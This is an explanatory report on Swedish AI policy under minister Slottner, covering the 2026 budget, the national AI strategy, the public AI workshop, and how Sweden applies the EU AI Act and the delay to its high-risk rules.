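The 2026 budget set aside 479 million kronor for AI and data, roughly 45 kronor per inhabitant, and the government expected to spend about 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030. The package was based on an agreement with the Sweden Democrats, Farivar's party.

Slottner (2025) listed the uses of the money in *Överlämning av utredningen om AI-förordningen*, his slides for a press conference on 6 October. They included AI in health care, digitisation at the National Archives, and the Swedish "AI factory" in Linköping, where companies and researchers can use powerful computers. IMY received more money for its regulatory sandbox, in which public bodies test an idea with the authority's advice on data protection before using it.

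The largest idea for public administration was the AI workshop (*AI-verkstad*), a common infrastructure where public bodies can develop, test and share AI tools and get help with procurement and law. The government assigned the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency to build it. Without it, each agency or municipality that wants to use AI has to find its own lawyers, engineers and secure computers, which a small municipality can hardly afford.

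The foundations were to be laid during 2026, and the workshop was to be fully operational in 2030, so it is too early to say whether it works. Later governments will receive most of the credit or blame.

Slottner could also cite a quicker result on cloud services, which are storage and computing power rented over the internet. Public bodies had long been unsure which services they could use lawfully and safely, especially when the supplier might move personal data outside the EU. The government promised a cloud policy in the AI strategy's action plan. By 28 May 2026 it had one, and it instructed PTS, the telecoms authority, to advise public bodies on balancing efficiency and security, according to Regeringen (2026).

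### A hundred assignments and the AI strategy

In December 2025 Slottner and Jessica Rosencrantz, the minister for EU affairs, presented AI and data assignments for more than a hundred agencies, county administrative boards, universities and colleges. Some had to develop their use of AI, while others mainly had to report on it. TechSverige welcomed the assignments this time, describing them in *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025) as entirely in line with its own proposals, though it wanted more.

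The AI strategy followed in February 2026, with a foreword by Kristersson and Slottner. The Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026) gives the main goal as placing Sweden among the world's ten leading AI countries. Sweden was also to lead the world in the use of AI in public administration. The strategy replaced the national approach of 2018, so it was the first only if that approach is not considered comprehensive.

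The main goal is hard to check because *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) names no ranking to measure it by. The strategy also mentions estimates that AI could save the public sector several billion kronor a year, but doesn't give their source. If these estimates are right, the savings would be several times the cost of the budget package.

In a comment published by AI Sweden (2026), the national centre for applied AI, its policy director Mikael Ljungblom welcomed the clear goals but said that reaching them would take courageous leadership and heavy investment. According to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen* (2026), Digg and PTS are to report jointly on the strategy by 28 February each year from 2027 to 2030, so the first report will come after Slottner's departure.

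The opposition was more worried about whether the agencies could handle AI. Malin Östh of the Left Party asked how Slottner would make sure that agencies with very sensitive data had the skills to use it lawfully and effectively. He answered on 25 February that not using AI also carried risks, and pointed to the workshop, the sandbox and the guidelines. He ended by saying he had great confidence in the agencies, according to Finansdepartementet's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor* (2026).

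Östh had a point about the order of events, since the agencies received their assignments four years before the workshop was due to be fully operational. The guidelines already existed, but they are not enough for an agency with few AI specialists.

Schools were another weak spot. On 28 May 2026 a member of the Riksdag asked Slottner how the government would ensure that ten-year-olds learned about AI, citing a fourth-grade class in which about 90 per cent of the pupils used AI and two thirds regarded it as a friend. The questioner complained in Riksdagen's *Ansvaret för att skolan rustar eleverna med kunskap om AI* (2026) that the government had deliberately excluded schools from the AI Commission's work. The strategy does cover schools, but it reserves teaching about AI's risks and opportunities for older pupils and wants younger ones to learn mainly without screens, so it does not answer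 the question about ten-year-olds. However, other ministers were responsible for school policy.

### What the EU AI Act means for a public body

Much of what a Swedish agency may do with AI depends on EU law. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates. European Commission's *AI Act* distinguishes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at workplaces and schools.
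- **High risk:** Uses that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights are lawful under strict conditions. Examples are exam scoring, recruitment and some decisions on public benefits.
- **Limited risk:** People must be told that they are dealing with AI. A municipality's chatbot, for instance, has to make clear that it is not a human being.
- **Minimal or no risk:** Most systems, such as spam filters, have no special duties under the Act.

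If an agency wanted to use AI to assess applications for housing allowance, the system would be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits. A tool that only sorted incoming forms by type might be exempt because it would perform a narrow procedural task. It would lose that exemption if it profiled the applicants, for example by predicting from their personal circumstances who is likely to cheat.

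The supplier must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. An agency that builds the system itself has these duties too.

Before using the system, the agency must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. It must then monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it is in use, and put trained staff in charge who can overrule it. An applicant who is refused the allowance can demand an explanation of the part AI played in the decision and can still appeal.

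These rules address a difficulty noted by the European Commission: it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular result, and therefore hard to know whether it has treated an applicant for a benefit unfairly. But the rules will not apply to such an agency for another year. They were due to apply to high-risk uses of this kind from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date in an amending law, the "AI omnibus". The Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*) and adopted its position on the final text on 16 June (Europaparlamentet och rådet, 2026).

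The main dates after the amendment are:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by existing AI services; ban on "nudification" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

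*AI-lagen träder i kraft* (Colliander, 2026) covers the August rules for chatbots, and *2 december* (Hannasdotter, 2026) covers the marking of AI-generated images, text and sound. Public authorities may have even longer to make their older systems comply, since the 2024 text gave them until 2 August 2030.

### Applying the Act in Sweden

Each member state must appoint authorities to supervise compliance with the Act. The Swedish government appointed an inquiry in September 2024, and Slottner received its report on 6 October 2025. The inquiry proposed a supplementary law, to take effect on 2 August 2026, and eleven supervisory authorities, with PTS as the main one. It also recommended letting the supervisors fine public bodies, a choice the EU leaves to each country. Only the courts' judicial work would be exempt.

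TechSverige (2025) was relieved that the inquiry added no special Swedish requirements and gave PTS the leading role. Region Dalarna, which would be subject to the law, also supported it in its *Svar på remiss från Finansdepartementet* (2026).

The consultation closed on 23 February 2026, which left little time before August. On 4 June the government temporarily assigned five agencies to act as national authorities under the Act. Svantesson, not Slottner, signed the decision (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026). PTS became responsible for benefit assessment, so it would supervise the agency in the example above. IMY's areas include law enforcement, migration and the courts.

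The assignment expires on 31 December 2026, and unless a law or a new decision replaces it, Sweden will begin 2027 without these supervisors. The government did not need the Riksdag's approval to issue it, but the assignment contains no provisions on fines, which the inquiry had included in the proposed law.

Sweden gives everyone a right to read official documents, but it is not obvious how that right applies to what an agency types into an AI system or gets out of it. On 3 September 2026, the government appointed an inquiry into this question, according to Regeringskansliet's *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI* (2026).

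### Slottner and the delay of the AI Act

Kristersson made the best-known Swedish statement on the Act. In June 2025 he became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). The next month he wrote to the European Commission to ask for a grace period and complain of overlapping rules, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) reported.

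Slottner presented the Act more favourably when he received the inquiry's report that October. His slides, which did not mention a delay, described the Act's goal as safe, ethical and fair AI, and its common rules as a way to reduce fragmentation and strengthen innovation.

In the February 2026 foreword, he and Kristersson wrote that Sweden was working to ensure that new AI legislation "is not introduced until the right standards are in place". They meant the technical specifications that detail how suppliers should meet the law's general requirements. They also took some credit for the simplifications the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

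This shifts the emphasis, but it doesn't clearly show that Slottner changed his view. He could support common rules and still want them to start later, and he shared the foreword with the prime minister, who had taken a public position months earlier. He also reported to the Riksdag's EU committee before meetings with other digital ministers, for example on 5 June 2026, according to Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2026).

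The case for waiting was reasonable, since an agency that buys a system before the standards exist may have to rebuild it. But the delay leaves people like the applicant for housing allowance without the Act's protection for another sixteen months, while the government urges agencies to use more AI.

### His views on AI, subject by subject

Efficiency was the argument closest to his original aim. In the strategy's foreword, he and Kristersson wrote that they hoped AI would free up time for meeting patients and speed up permit processing. The strategy also notes that the population is ageing and that a smaller share of it will be of working age. This concern would have been familiar to Slottner as a former commissioner for elderly care.

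On **competitiveness**, Slottner argued that Sweden would lose influence as well as money if it fell behind. He told Östh that other countries and actors might then decide how AI developed and which values shaped it. When he presented the strategy, he also hoped that AI would make Sweden more technologically independent. This is in slight tension with the strategy's aim of keeping access to international suppliers' tools, though a country can want both.

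His answers on privacy and legal certainty were mostly about support for those who use AI. He told Östh that the government's assignments had stressed ethics, security and non-discrimination, and that the sandbox would help more organisations use AI with strong protection for privacy. When the Social Democrat Anna-Belle Strömberg asked about consumers, he referred to existing legislation such as the Marketing Act (Finansdepartementet, *Konsumentskydd i en AI-driven marknad*, 2025).

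He was optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The foreword credits Sweden's employers and unions with a long record of handling change together, and recommends seeing new technology "as an opportunity rather than a threat". It gives no estimate of how many jobs AI might replace or create.

Slottner said less about **security**, much of which his colleagues handled. He told Östh that the AI workshop would help strengthen cybersecurity in public administration. But the Ministry of Defence prepared the government's decision of 9 July 2026 on AI-driven cyber threats. The decision tasked the signals intelligence agency, FRA, with coordinating work against these threats and acting as the contact for companies that make advanced models (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, 2026).

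There is very little on **loss of human control**. In the foreword, he and Kristersson wrote that people who do not know how AI works may worry about handing over too much responsibility to it, and they proposed education as the answer. The strategy goes slightly further by asking for concerns about "future existential risks" to be taken seriously, but it also proposes guidance and basic knowledge for the public in response. Neither text discusses what the state should do if an AI system escaped human control, and no statement by Slottner alone on that question is known.
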